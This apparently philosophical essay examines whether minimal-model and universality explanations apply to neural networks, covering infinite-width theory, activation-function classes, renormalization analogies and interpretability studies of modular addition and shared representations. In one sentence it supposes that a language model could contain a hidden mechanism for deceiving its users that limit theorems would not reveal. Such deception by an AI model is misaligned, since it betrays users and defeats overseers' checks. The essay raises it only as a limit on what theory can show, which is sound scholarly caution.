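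Some people will find the test too weak. Batterman and Rice would also want an explanation of why such different systems share the relevant features, which the test doesn't require. A physicist who uses "universality" in the technical sense could complain that a pendulum passes. Craver and Kaplan would object that an explanation could pass while leaving the mechanism unknown. This objection matters most for neural networks, because people checking whether an AI system is safe often want to know how it produces its answers, not only which details don't affect them.

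Others will find the test too strong. Povich could say that an accurate account of what a pattern depends on is already an explanation, and that demonstrating irrelevance is only how we learn that the account is right. Sullivan thinks that a model can improve our understanding by showing how something is possible, before there is much evidence that it actually happens that way. Brancazio and Meyer would add that Beer's agents explain without a demonstration of irrelevance or a particular animal as their target. An account that fails the test can still be an explanation, but not a minimal-model explanation. For example, an evolved agent can show how circles and diamonds might be told apart without representations, but this doesn't show whether any animal does it that way.

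## Is there a result for neural networks like the one for fluids?

There is a similar result for very wide networks, which have many units in each layer. As the width grows, most of the random details of an untrained network average out, and a short formula gives the statistics of its outputs. Theorists have extended this to training, where the result depends on how the network's parameters scale with its width. Much of this has been proved, but it is harder to establish how well it describes the networks people use.

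### Why wide networks become Gaussian

Consider one unit in the second layer of an untrained network. It receives signals from n hidden units in the first layer. Before it applies its fixed nonlinear function (the activation function), its value is

z = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + wₙ·hₙ

Here hⱼ is the output of hidden unit j for a given input, and the bias is zero for simplicity. The weights wⱼ are drawn independently at random with mean zero and variance C/n. Dividing the variance by n keeps z from growing as the network gets wider.

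The terms are independent because each hidden unit has its own random weights, and each term is typically about 1/√n in size. The sum therefore behaves like the rescaled sums in the coin and waiting-time example. Its variance is the same at every width, and its fourth cumulant shrinks as 1/n.

In the limit, z is Gaussian, and its variance is C times the average of h². This result depends on the weights w only through their variance, so weights that take two equally likely values give the same limit as Gaussian weights with the same variance. The result doesn't hold for weights from a Cauchy distribution, because their variance isn't finite.

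This argument requires a sum with many terms, but a first-layer unit sums only as many terms as the input has numbers. Suppose the input is the single number 1 and the activation function is tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. If the first-layer weights are +1 or −1, h² is always 0.58. If they are Gaussian with the same variance, h² averages 0.39. The next layer is Gaussian in both cases, but its variance differs. So the shape of the first-layer weight distribution can still matter, however wide the network is. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021, based on research with Boris Hanin) uses a first layer that is exactly Gaussian, which avoids the problem.

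The same reasoning covers several inputs at once. For example, the network's outputs for two pictures are jointly Gaussian, and a function called the kernel gives their covariance. The kernel depends on the architecture, the activation function and the variance of the weights, but not on the individual weights.

### Training with fixed features

An untrained network is not very useful, so the result would be of limited interest if it didn't extend to training. Let θ₀ be the network's initial parameters and θ its parameters later on. If they have changed only a little, the output for an input x is approximately

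f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each parameter. It is evaluated at the initial parameters, so it stays fixed during training. The formula is therefore an ordinary linear regression in which the entries of the gradient are the features of the input, and training changes only their coefficients.

We can see what this implies by following one training step. Suppose the network's prediction for a training example x′ is too high by an amount e. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the parameters by −η·e·∇f(x′), where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The prediction for any other input x then changes by

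−η·e·K(x, x′), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one input changes the prediction for another. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that K stays fixed throughout training in the infinite-width limit. One can then write down the trained network's predictions without simulating the training.

A wide network can learn while its parameters hardly move. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of n units, and its output is divided by √n. Each parameter then has a gradient of about 1/√n and moves by about that much. This changes the output by about 1/√n times 1/√n, or 1/n, so the n units together change it by an amount that doesn't depend on the width. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, each weight need only move by about 1% of its typical size.

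But the hidden units' responses also change by only about 1/√n. In the limit they don't change at all, so the network can't learn new features, such as a unit that responds to fur. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that theories based on this limit often overestimate how many examples a real network needs. Roberts and Yaida also point out that the trained network doesn't depend on the details of the learning algorithm in the limit, but does in practice.

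That second mismatch is a warning about minimal models. The proof that the algorithm is irrelevant is correct, but it applies to a limit, and changing the algorithm of an ordinary network will make a difference. The limit is still useful. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to this linear regime during fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular task.

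### A different scaling

The absence of feature learning turns out to be a consequence of dividing the output by √n. If we divide by n and make the learning rate proportional to n, we get a different limit:

| | Output divided by √n | Output divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Constant | Proportional to n |
| Output before training | Does not depend on width | Shrinks as 1/√n |
| Change in each weight | Shrinks as 1/√n | Does not depend on width |
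| Change in the output | Does not depend on width | Does not depend on width |

Dividing by n gives each weight less influence on the output, so the weights have to move further to change it by the same amount. The hidden units' responses therefore change too, even at infinite width. Theorists call this the rich regime, as opposed to the lazy regime, where the features stay fixed.

Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed in 2019 that a finite network can be in either regime, in an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three, using inputs of two numbers each. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. So width alone doesn't determine whether a network learns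 features.

For deeper networks, each layer needs its own scaling. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the scaling rules by writing settings such as the learning rate as η₀·n^c and asking which exponents c give sensible training as the width n goes to infinity. Every choice of exponents that keeps training stable and lets the network learn leads to one of two kinds of limit. In the first, the network's features stay fixed, and in the second they change during training. The rules for the second kind are called the maximal update parametrization.

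If training under these rules approaches a limit as the width grows, the best η₀ should level off too, so engineers could find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on text from Wikipedia. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the usual scaling, but stayed nearly constant under the maximal update parametrization.

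This is good evidence that the width is irrelevant to the best η₀, at least over the range they tried. It comes from an intervention, since the experimenters changed the width and held the scaling rules fixed. But it concerns only one setting, and two networks with the same best learning rate can still have different loss curves. A wider network will usually reach a lower loss. Simon and colleagues add that the theory describes the limit as the width goes to infinity, and doesn't fully explain why the transfer works so well at ordinary widths. More recent experiments suggest that a few statistics of the network quickly approach stable values as it gets wider and roughly determine the best settings, but this is more an observation than a derivation.

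### Universality classes of activation functions

Roberts and Yaida use the term "universality class" for groups of activation functions that behave alike in deep networks. Let K now stand for the variance of a unit's value z for a single input. In a very wide network with zero biases, K changes from one layer to the next according to

K_next = C · (average of σ(z)²)

where σ is the activation function and z is Gaussian with variance K. Adding a layer takes the place of a renormalization step. The calculation averages over everything the earlier layer could have done and keeps only the distribution it produces in the next.

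The activation function ReLU returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise. This halves the average of z², so K_next = C·K/2. The signal keeps its size if C is 2. After 20 layers, its variance falls to about a millionth of its original value if C is 1, and grows more than three thousandfold if C is 3. Either change would make a deep network very hard to train. Roberts and Yaida call a setting critical if it avoids both problems and also preserves small differences between inputs. Activation functions made of two straight lines that meet at zero, such as ReLU, form one class. Each has its own critical C, and at that value they all preserve the size of the signal.

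The functions tanh and sine belong to another class. For small z, tanh(z) is about z − z³/3, so its square is about z² − (2/3)z⁴. The average of z⁴ for a Gaussian is 3K², and with C equal to 1 we get

K_next ≈ K − 2K²

This means that 1/K grows by about 2 per layer, so K is about 1/(2L) after L layers. For sine, the same calculation shows that each layer turns K into about K − K², so K is about 1/L after L layers. After 100 layers, K is about 0.005 for tanh and 0.01 for sine, almost regardless of the size of the input. Both fall in proportion to 1/L, and the whole class shares that exponent, much as different magnets share a critical exponent. The constant factor depends only on how the function bends near zero.

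The calculation also shows which functions don't belong. A smooth function has a fixed point at K = 0 only if it passes through zero with a nonzero slope. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, doesn't pass through zero, and making it critical would require biases with a negative variance. Shifting it down to pass through zero solves the problem by turning it into a rescaled tanh. Shifting softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, doesn't work because its curvature pushes K away from the fixed point. GELU and SWISH, two other smoothed versions of ReLU, have fixed points that attract the signal from one side and repel it from the other.

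These are universality classes in nearly the physicist's sense, with a flow, fixed points and shared exponents. But they describe only how signals travel through an untrained network. This helps to explain why some deep networks train and others don't, but it doesn't imply that two trained networks with activation functions from the same class will behave alike. The advice that follows from these classes also isn't always decisive in practice. Roberts and Yaida recommend ReLU or tanh over GELU and SWISH, yet many language models use GELU or relatives of SWISH. Those models also have components that keep signals at a reasonable size, which a plain stack of layers lacks.

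### Depth against width

At finite width, the units in a layer are not quite independent, because they all receive the same signals. If the previous layer happens to respond strongly, every unit in the next layer has a larger variance. The size of this shared fluctuation measures how far the network is from the infinite-width limit.

In a critical ReLU network, each layer adds a new fluctuation to those from earlier layers. Roberts and Yaida calculate that after L layers of width n, the relative variance of the signal's strength is about 5L/n, as long as this is small. With 10 layers of 1,000 units, it is 0.05, so the strength typically varies by about 22% from one random seed to another. With 100 layers of the same width, the formula gives 0.5, or about 70%, and is no longer reliable. The factor depends on the activation function and is 2/3 for tanh instead of 5, but the variance is proportional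 to L/n in both classes.

So whether a network is wide enough depends on how deep it is. When L/n is close to zero, the infinite-width theory is accurate. When L/n is small but not negligible, a term proportional to 1/n can correct the theory. When L/n is large, the network behaves so differently from seed to seed that no simple description works. Roberts and Yaida argue that most practical networks are in the middle range, and they show that residual connections, which let signals skip layers, allow a network to be deeper before it becomes chaotic.

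In renormalization terms, these corrections are "relevant" because they grow with every step. For the coin and the waiting time, the differences from a Gaussian shrank with every round. Widening a network brings it closer to the Gaussian limit, but deepening it moves it further away.

Roberts and Yaida use the term "minimal model" for the theory with the 1/n correction, because the infinite-width theory leaves out too much. In the corrected theory, hidden features change during training and the learning algorithm matters. They treat feature learning as an effect of finite width, whereas the maximal update parametrization produces it at infinite width. Both claims can hold because they rest on different scalings, so whether finite width is an essential detail depends on how the network is scaled.

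### Do networks perform renormalization themselves?

A different idea is that a deep network carries out renormalization on its data. A network that recognises cats might combine pixels into edges, edges into patches of fur, and patches into ears and tails, discarding detail at each stage. In 2014 the physicists Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab described an exact correspondence between one form of renormalization and stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, which are simple networks that learn to reproduce the statistics of their data. When they trained such a stack on configurations of the Ising model, its units came to respond to blocks of neighbouring arrows.

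Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick disputed the comparison, arguing that renormalization is more like supervised learning, in which someone supplies the right answers, than like the unsupervised learning that Mehta and Schwab studied. A physicist who renormalizes a magnet has already decided that large-scale behaviour matters and small-scale detail is noise, whereas nobody tells an unsupervised network which details to discard. A picture's fine texture might be noise to someone looking for cats but essential to someone identifying a sofa's fabric.

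Mehta and Schwab claim that a network removes irrelevant details from its data. Even if they are right, this would not give us a minimal-model explanation of networks. For that, we would need to show that details of the network are irrelevant to its own behaviour.

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, aim at something closer to this. They acknowledge that neither data nor networks have an agreed notion of scale, so they have to choose one. Their starting point is a very wide network trained on P examples. The kernel divides the function it has to learn into numbered patterns, and the network learns a fraction

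λₖ/(λₖ + κ/P)

of pattern k. Here κ is the amount of noise in the training, and λₖ measures how easily the network learns the pattern. With λₖ·P/κ equal to 9, the network learns 90% of the pattern, and with 1/9 it learns 10%. In many real datasets λₖ falls roughly as a power of k, say as 1/k². Four times as much data then lets the network learn about twice as many patterns.

The renormalization step removes the patterns that are hardest to learn and renumbers the rest. Peraza Coppola and colleagues then add a small term to the theory, which can represent the effect of finite width or of a different loss function, and ask whether it grows or shrinks. In physics, a single number usually answers this question, but here the answer depends on the range of patterns considered, partly because the patterns form a discrete list and partly because they all influence one another. They still find a form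 of universality. With enough data, the networks behave as if the extra term were absent, unless too much of the target function lies in the patterns that are hard to learn.

Their theory also suggests why good settings might carry over between networks. A small problem with little data and a large one with more data can lie on the same path through the space of systems, and if they do, their statistics should be comparable. The theory covers only networks close to the infinite-width limit, so it is some way from explaining language models. How much a correction matters also depends on the choice of procedure. A correction for finite width grows when the procedure adds layers, but similar corrections matter less as the amount of data grows.

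### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and their 12 co-authors think results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe training using coarse statistics, as the theory of gases describes pressure without following individual molecules. They want it to make numerical predictions about typical networks, unlike older theories that proved guarantees for the worst case. Their evidence is solvable toy models, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, rules for choosing settings, and behaviour that recurs across different networks.

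The toy models show why the four conditions are useful. If we remove the activation functions from a deep network, we can often solve the equations that describe its training exactly, and the network learns the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions first. But this resemblance doesn't prove that activation functions are irrelevant to the tendency, so the network without them is a toy model and not yet a minimal model.

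One of the empirical laws does better. It concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in three architectures that when every training step uses all the data, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. A parabola is enough to explain the value 2/η. If the loss is ½·s·θ², where s is the curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − η·s. With a learning rate of 0.01, 2/η is 200. A curvature of 190 gives a factor of −0.9, so θ jumps back and forth across zero in shrinking steps, while a curvature of 210 gives −1.1, so the jumps grow.

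On a parabola, the jumps would grow forever. In a real network, the growing jumps push the parameters towards regions where the loss is less curved, and the sharpness falls back to 2/η. Alex Damian and colleagues derived this from the cubic term in the expansion of the loss. A very simple model therefore predicts this value correctly for very different networks, and we know why the rest of the network makes little difference to it. We don't yet know why the sharpness rises.

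Simon and colleagues use "universal" more loosely than physicists do. They point out that different architectures often perform about equally well, that very different datasets share statistical properties, and that separately trained networks can learn similar internal representations. In their most striking example, image generators, which turn random noise into pictures, produced nearly identical images from the same noise despite having different architectures. They mention renormalization only as an analogy, alongside the tendency of unrelated species to evolve similar solutions. These patterns still need an explanation, and Simon and colleagues take them as a sign that a simple one may exist.

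They list ten open questions:

- Which solvable models capture learning that is both deep and nonlinear?
- What would a theory of natural data look like?
- Do networks minimise some form of complexity?
- How should we define the features they learn?
- Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones?
- Can we understand and eliminate all the settings that engineers now tune?
- Can we predict the exponents of scaling laws?
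- How does the curvature of the loss affect what networks learn?
- What makes a good optimizer?
- In what sense do separately trained networks learn similar representations?

The question about finite and infinite networks matters most for minimal-model explanations. The Discretization Hypothesis, as Simon and colleagues call it, is the view that finite networks are approximations to infinite ones. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells, and smaller cells approximate the continuous atmosphere better. Similarly, a wider network might approximate an infinite one better. On this view, finite size saves computation but otherwise tends to make a network worse. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that couldn't be achieved in another way. The feature learning that Roberts and Yaida attribute to finite width isn't a counterexample, because changing the scaling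 also produces it.

### Do large language models qualify?

For wide networks, the first three of the four conditions are well supported. Networks with different random weights have the same statistics, a calculation shows why the differences don't affect those statistics, and we know several changes that put a network outside the class, such as giving the weights infinite variance or making the network too deep for its width. In this respect the theory is arguably better than that of the lattice gas, whose derivation relies on a doubtful assumption about collisions.

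The fourth condition, evidence that the target lies inside the boundary, is harder to meet for a large trained language model. Such a model learns features during its main training, so the theory with fixed features can't fully describe it. The rich limit is a better candidate, and the transfer of learning rates between transformers supports it. But this theory usually holds the amount of data fixed while the width goes to infinity, and real models have widths far smaller than the number of examples they are trained on. An infinitely large network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so theorists can't use such a limit to work out how the loss depends on model size. To do that, they have to let the model and the dataset grow together, and the outcome can depend on the ratio between them.

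Depth raises a similar problem. In a network with residual connections, one can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by the square root of the depth. Both give a well-behaved limit, but transformers learn qualitatively different solutions in the two limits, and Simon and colleagues say it isn't clear which limit is more important. Transformers can also grow in other ways, such as by adding attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a text.

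A direct test would be to train the same language model at several widths, with the scaling rules held fixed, and measure how quickly its behaviour converges. If the differences in some quantity shrink steadily towards zero, the infinite network is a good minimal model for that quantity. This could well be true of the average loss but not of a rare skill. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Even a language model that is provably close to its infinite-width limit could contain a mechanism for deceiving its users, and the limit theorems would not show where it is.

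## Do networks that behave alike work alike inside?

Infinite-width theory can predict some of a network's statistics without identifying what its units have learned to detect. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers. It starts by looking inside them for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in a picture. A circuit is a set of closely linked features and the weights that connect them.

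In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which is that different networks learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) summarises their evidence, which came from image networks. Many of these networks had detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture in their early layers, and similar circuits computed these features. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can study a small network and expect much of what they learn to hold for large ones.

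Physicists mean almost the opposite by universality. Water and gasoline flow alike although their molecules are different, whereas the interpretability hypothesis says that networks that behave alike are also alike inside. If that is right, a common-features account may be enough to explain why networks behave similarly. A minimal-model explanation is more useful if networks produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, because we then need to explain why the differences don't matter. The best-studied test uses an arithmetic task simple enough for researchers to decode almost the whole network.

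### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 with modulus 12. With modulus 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and 100 + 20 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs. It memorised them first and learned to add the other pairs only much later, a delay called grokking. When they took the trained network apart, they found that it adds as follows:

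1. Pick a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. Place a on a circle at the angle wa, so that its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b.
2. Combine the coordinates to get those of the angle w(a + b). For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 for the correct answer and less for all the others.
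4. Do this for several frequencies and add up the scores.

One frequency would work in principle, but the best wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), or 0.9985, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a tiny error could change the network's answer. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

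The evidence for this account comes largely from interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change.

### The clock and the pizza

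In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the clock. They found that similar networks can add in another way. They used modulus 59, but a clock face shows the idea. Suppose we take the pairs of hours that add up to 1, such as 12 and 1, 11 and 2, or 7 and 6, and mark the point halfway between the two hours in each pair. All the marks lie on one line through the centre, which runs from midway between 12 and 1 to midway between 6 and 7. Each sum has its own line, so a network can add two numbers by averaging their positions and checking which line the result is on. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza, because the regions around the lines look like slices.

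The two methods give an answer c these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It doesn't depend on c, so it never changes which answer scores highest, but it can make all the scores very small. If the two numbers are exactly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and the direction is lost. With modulus 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoint of the worst pairs is about 2.7% of the way from the centre to the edge. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs nearly opposite on one are closer together on another.

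Which method a network learns depends on its design. The clock method multiplies coordinates, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues found that a standard transformer learned the clock, while one with attention fixed at a constant learned the pizza. After they isolated one circle in the second network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the clock formula for about 75%. When they gradually increased attention across many networks, the method switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch.

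Many of their networks used neither method. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular arrangements, and fewer than 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Both descriptions may be fair, because how often a structure recurs depends on the architectures and training settings tested.

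### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders, each of which rules out most of the candidates. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

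This exact method needs a modulus with suitable factors, and 59 and 113 are prime. The networks do something similar with waves. With modulus 59, a wave of frequency 2 peaks at 0 and again near 29 and 30, so its values at those numbers are nearly the same. A wave of frequency 5 is high at 0 and low at 29 and 30, but it is high again at 12, where the first wave is low. Neither separates 0 from 1 very well, but a wave of frequency 29 does. Each wave picks out an approximate remainder class, and the sum of several waves is clearly highest at one number.

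Hidden units in all the architectures McCracken and colleagues tested fit this description. Before applying its nonlinear function, a typical first-layer unit computes one wave in a plus one wave in b, both with the same frequency. When the researchers relabelled the numbers so that every unit had frequency 1, units from clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention looked alike. In plain networks with up to four layers, they could replace all the hidden units with sums of such waves and keep 100% accuracy.

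McCracken and colleagues' template makes predictions, so it is more than a description vague enough to cover any two algorithms. With a composite modulus such as 66, the networks preferred frequencies that correspond to exact remainder classes. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to a method of searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is helpful, but it also implies that the networks' implementations differ.

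In a follow-up by the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They plotted the joint activity of all the first-layer units of one frequency for every pair of numbers. In both networks, two directions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc expected from averaging positions on a circle. The same pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the textbook clock, which computes the angle of the sum directly, "does not occur naturally in practice".

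A plain network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of adding their positions first, looked different. Its units formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps each number's position separate. Adding the two positions flattens the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat both shapes as one family. They suggest that networks may learn either a universal shape or a flattened version of it.

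This is more compatible with the trigonometric account than it seems. Nanda and colleagues found the coordinates of a + b in the activity of the hidden units after the nonlinear function, while the disc appears before it. A network can average the positions first and then recover the angle of the sum.

### When the difference matters

Suppose one network follows the clock formula, another follows the pizza formula, and both get all 12,769 pairs right. The difference between the formulas is irrelevant to predicting their answers, but only in the uninteresting sense that, given a complete list of a network's answers, nothing else about the network helps predict them.

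The difference affects how well the networks work when damaged. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles from the positions that their two networks assign to numbers, the clock network still got every pair right, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With one circle, the pizza network got 32.8% right, and it failed completely for pairs separated by certain distances, as the extra factor in its formula predicts. The shared disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found doesn't contradict this result, because two networks can have the same geometry in their first layer and still differ in how much their answers depend on the distance between the numbers.

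The formulas also predict different responses to altered inputs. Suppose an experimenter moves the point for a to the centre of the circle and leaves b alone. Every term in the clock formula multiplies a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, so all the scores become zero and the formula gives no answer. The pizza formula uses the midpoint of a and b, which now lies in the same direction from the centre as b. The midpoint of b and b also lies in that direction, so the formula gives b + b, which would be 6 on a clock face with b at 3. Trained networks only approximate these formulas, so one would have to run the experiment to be sure, but two networks that give the same answers on every ordinary input could plausibly differ here.

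Changing the weights slightly, compressing the networks or giving them an unusual input can therefore reveal a difference that ordinary tests miss. Modular addition is unusually safe from this problem because researchers can test every pair of numbers, whereas a language model has too many possible inputs to test them all.

### Families that recur

Chughtai and colleagues extended the clock algorithm to other kinds of arithmetic, such as combining shuffles of cards. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. One shuffle followed by another is again a shuffle, and the order usually matters, unlike in addition. The shuffles form what mathematicians call a group. Mathematicians can represent a group by giving each element, here each shuffle, a matrix (a square table of numbers), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two shuffles. The simplest useful representation gives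 each shuffle a single number, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them to get the matrix for ab, and gives each candidate c a score. The score is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for "a, then b, then undo c". It is highest when undoing c restores the original order, which means c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), and the algorithm becomes the clock algorithm.

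Chughtai and colleagues trained plain networks and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds for each. All of the networks fitted the algorithm, but they used different representations. The researchers also trained 50 networks on the shuffles of five cards, changing only the seed. These networks most often learned two representations, typically the +1/−1 one and one that uses 4 × 4 matrices. Others learned more representations or different ones, and none learned the one that uses 6 × 6 matrices. The order in which the networks learned their representations also varied.

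They describe this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. The networks share a principle and a set of possible features, but a researcher who has worked out how one network operates can't predict which of those features the next will use.

Even the shared principle is in dispute. McCracken and colleagues report that Dashiell Stander and colleagues later decoded networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a different algorithm, based on sorting the shuffles into classes that resemble remainder classes. McCracken and colleagues see this as support for their template and conjecture that it covers all groups. They studied only modular addition, so the conjecture is still a guess about the many groups in between.

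An apparent difference can also come from the method of analysis. Earlier work found that networks trained on modular multiplication used nearly all the frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply with modulus 113 and found that it, too, uses only a few frequencies if the numbers are listed as successive powers of one number. This order turns multiplication into addition. With modulus 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth, their product is the sixth, which is 1.

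### Counting matches in language models

Nobody has decoded a large language model this thoroughly, so researchers count matching parts instead. Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. For every pair of units from different models, they measured how closely the units' activity was correlated over 100 million fragments of text. Only 1% to 5% of the units had a consistent match across the models.

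The other 95% or more of each network isn't necessarily unique, because two networks could represent the same feature with different combinations of units, which a comparison of single units would miss. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

The dictionary also depends on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, Llama 3 8B, and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, but only about 30% of them appeared in both. They saw similar disagreement in other models, though its size depended on the type of autoencoder. If two dictionaries for one network differ this much, a low overlap between dictionaries for two networks is weak evidence that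 the networks differ, though a high overlap would be more informative.

### Do representations converge?

The most ambitious claim about shared internals is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It concerns how a network arranges its inputs overall rather than the network's individual parts. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it, the hypothesis is that pictures, texts and sounds are partial views of the same reality, and that networks come to represent that reality in the same way as they grow and improve.

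Their main measure compares two lists for each of about a thousand captioned pictures: the ten other pictures that a vision network represents most similarly to it, and the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to its caption. The score is the average fraction of items that appear on both lists, counting a picture and its caption as the same item. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, or fewer than two items in ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from complete.

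Later work has been mixed. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how much of the similarity would appear by chance. Larger networks can get higher scores for uninteresting reasons, such as having more layers. Comparing each layer of one 24-layer network with each layer of another gives 576 scores, and the highest of so many noisy scores will be fairly high even if the networks have nothing in common. To correct for this, researchers can shuffle the items, which removes any real correspondence, and see what scores remain.

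*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for three measures of overall geometry (CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance) but survived for measures based on nearest neighbours. Larger networks were more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them. This supports a more modest hypothesis than the original. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between performance and similarity is limited to a nearest-neighbour measure, and that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

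Researchers also have some freedom in deciding what counts as the same representation. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform". Ignoring a rotation of all the points, for instance, seems harmless because it leaves the distances between them unchanged. But if any transformation were allowed, two networks would count as identical as long as both kept every input distinct. The hypothesis is definite only once someone specifies which differences to ignore, as a physicist does when choosing what to average out.

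*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more philosophical objection, which it calls the disjunction problem. Suppose two networks both place pictures of cows close together, but nearly all the cows in their training data stood on grass. Their internal states might represent cows, grass, or either. A statistical match between the networks can't settle which, because they would match in all three cases, but showing both networks a cow on a beach could. The similarity scores are therefore better evidence that networks organise familiar data alike than that they have found the same concepts.

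### The same picture, drawn differently

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that networks with identical outputs can be organised very differently inside. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture, taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from random variations. Kumar's team trained others with gradient descent to draw the same pictures, including a skull.

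The outputs were nearly the same. But changing a single weight in the evolved network could open and close the skull's mouth, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had little to do with the skull's parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. The network stores one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several disconnected pieces, and these pieces also affect things that should be independent. They worry that large models are organised like this too, which could harm their ability to generalise, be creative and keep learning.

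The comparison was made by looking at pictures of what each unit does and at the effects of changing weights, without a numerical similarity score. The networks are also very small, and each learns only one picture. A network that must draw millions of pictures gains more from reusing what it has learned about faces. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the same output doesn't guarantee the same organisation, but only a reason to check whether large models are fractured.

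### Mechanism and irrelevance

One way to explain a network's behaviour is to show that its mechanism is irrelevant. Does that compete with explaining the mechanism? Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that mechanistic interpretability seeks explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Roughly, these explanations concern the trained network itself, refer to things that are really in it, trace causes step by step, and could turn out to be wrong.

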